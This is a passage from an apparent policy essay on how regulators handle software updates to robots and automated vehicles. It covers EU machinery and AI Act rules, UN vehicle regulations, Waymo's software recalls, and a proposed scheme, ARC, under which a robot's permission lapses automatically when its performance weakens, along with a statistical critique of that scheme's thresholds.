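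Suppliers who update often may prefer full quality assurance. They must then report any changes they plan to make to their quality system, and the notified body audits them periodically and may visit unannounced. This route is probably more practical for frequent retraining, provided the auditors look closely at how the supplier decides that a new model is good enough.

### Road vehicles and numbered software

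Road vehicle rules already work in a similar way. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority audits the maker's system for managing software updates before approving the vehicle type. Software for approved functions carries identification numbers linked to the relevant regulation. If an update changes something the approval covers, the maker has to obtain an extension or a new approval, and the number changes, but an update that affects only the music player requires neither approval step.

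Numbers tied to the approval of a software version would be useful for robots. European machines must be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, but an inspector also needs to know whether anyone assessed that version, which the number would show. If a robot arm changed its own weights every night, the number would go out of date each time, unless it identified the limits on learning instead of the model.

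The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists the approval regulation as No. 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

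Makers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). A robot regulator could set the same requirements, because a safety case that the maker has to keep defending suits changing software better than a single test does.

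The rules haven't settled every question about updates, though. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists "system updates" among the UN working group's topics for future consideration. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the motoring federation FIA, also describes the rules as a beginning that will need refinement.

### Recalls by software update

In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority approves them before sale. If a safety defect appears, the maker must recall the vehicles, but owners don't always have to take them to a garage.

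Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had software that could make its cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. All 3,067 recalled vehicles therefore had the new software before the recall was publicly announced on 11 December, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

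Updating a whole fleet in under two weeks is a great advantage when the old software is dangerous, but nobody outside the company had to confirm that the update worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into this on 6 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Those incidents show that the update didn't end the problem, but they don't prove it was useless. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so more incidents would be expected even if the cars had improved.

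Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them enter closed construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

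Waymo recalled the same 4,488 vehicles a second time because they might not stay stopped after a police officer's hand signal. The recall covers software older than an update of 17 September 2026, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), so Waymo had again released the fix before filing.

Rivers also cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A good average can hide repeated failures in one situation, as it can in tests of robot updates.

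A European robot maker has a comparable duty to correct unsafe products, although a "recall" in the Machinery Regulation means getting the product back from the user. The maker of a self-assessed arm could send out a corrective update at once, whereas the supplier of a certified people detector would usually need the notified body's approval first. That review might catch a fix that doesn't work, but customers would keep using the old detector in the meantime unless the supplier told them to stop their machines. Restricting the robot immediately and testing the repair before lifting the restriction avoids both releasing a bad fix and leaving the unsafe robot in unrestricted use. Waymo is now doing something close to this on freeways.

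### Permission that lapses when the evidence weakens

California withdrew Waymo's permission for one kind of driving because the cars were performing badly, without having to decide whether the software had changed enough to need a new certificate. *ARC*, Eide and Holt's September 2026 proposal, would make such withdrawals automatic for robots.

Each permission for a robot to do one class of task at one site would start as provisional. For a robot that works near people in a care home and needs help only occasionally, the suggested conditions for full permission are:

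- at least 400 hours of supervised work at the site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- a score of at least 98% for following its fallback procedure, which includes securing what it holds, moving to a safe position and calling the person responsible
- no unresolved near miss or injury

If the robot later fails the conditions for keeping its permission, the permission is automatically suspended and the robot drops one level of autonomy. A near miss or minor injury also suspends the permission. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

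This would cover changes that Article 3(16) misses. If people had to step in more often because of glossy boxes or a moved packing table, the warehouse arm would lose its permission even though nobody had modified it. The maker couldn't keep that permission by arguing that it had planned the learning.

Nobody has tested whether the scheme works. The measurements Eide and Holt cite, which come from ASIMOV, concern how AI models handle physical limits, not how permissions should lapse. Their worked example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home, uses invented scores. They describe the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation, and they have not fully specified how assessors would score a robot or how anyone would check which learning mode it uses. They hope that ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on care robots that runs until 2029, could supply data. Comments on the authorisation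 scheme closed on 30 November 2026.

400 hours seems too short. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs four times as many would still pass about 9% of the time, and one that exactly meets the limit would fail about 26% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below the limit, a robot would need to run for about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

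The scheme also depends on honest records. The site operator would help to authorise the robot and would lose the use of it after reporting a near miss, so it would have a strong reason to report fewer of them. Letting workers report directly to an outside body would help. Even an accurate count of interventions, however, would not show that an arm had stopped slowing down near people.

A permission that lapses would work best alongside certification. Certification would cover the robot's design, and the permission would cover how it performs at one site. For the warehouse arm, I would start with automatic speed reductions, which are easy to reverse after a false alarm, before relying on automatic revocation.

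### What triggers a new decision

| Regime | Trigger | Who has to act | Are planned changes exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery in use | A change that adds danger and needs the protective measures in Article 3(16) | Whoever makes the change, except private users | Yes |
| EU type-examination certificate | A change to the type that may affect compliance, a relevant change in the state of the art, or expiry after at most five years | The maker and the notified body | No |
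| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI that it still covers directly | A change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider | Yes, if planned in the initial assessment |
| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The maker and the FDA | Yes, under an authorised change control plan |
| Aviation, current approach to learned models | A new version of the model | The designer and the regulator | No |
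| UN Regulation 156 | An update that changes something the vehicle's approval covers | The maker and the approval authority | No |
| US road vehicles | A safety defect, which leads to a recall instead of a new approval | The maker, overseen by NHTSA | No |
| ARC (proposal only) | Worse performance at the site, a near miss or an injury | Nobody for the suspension, which is automatic | No |
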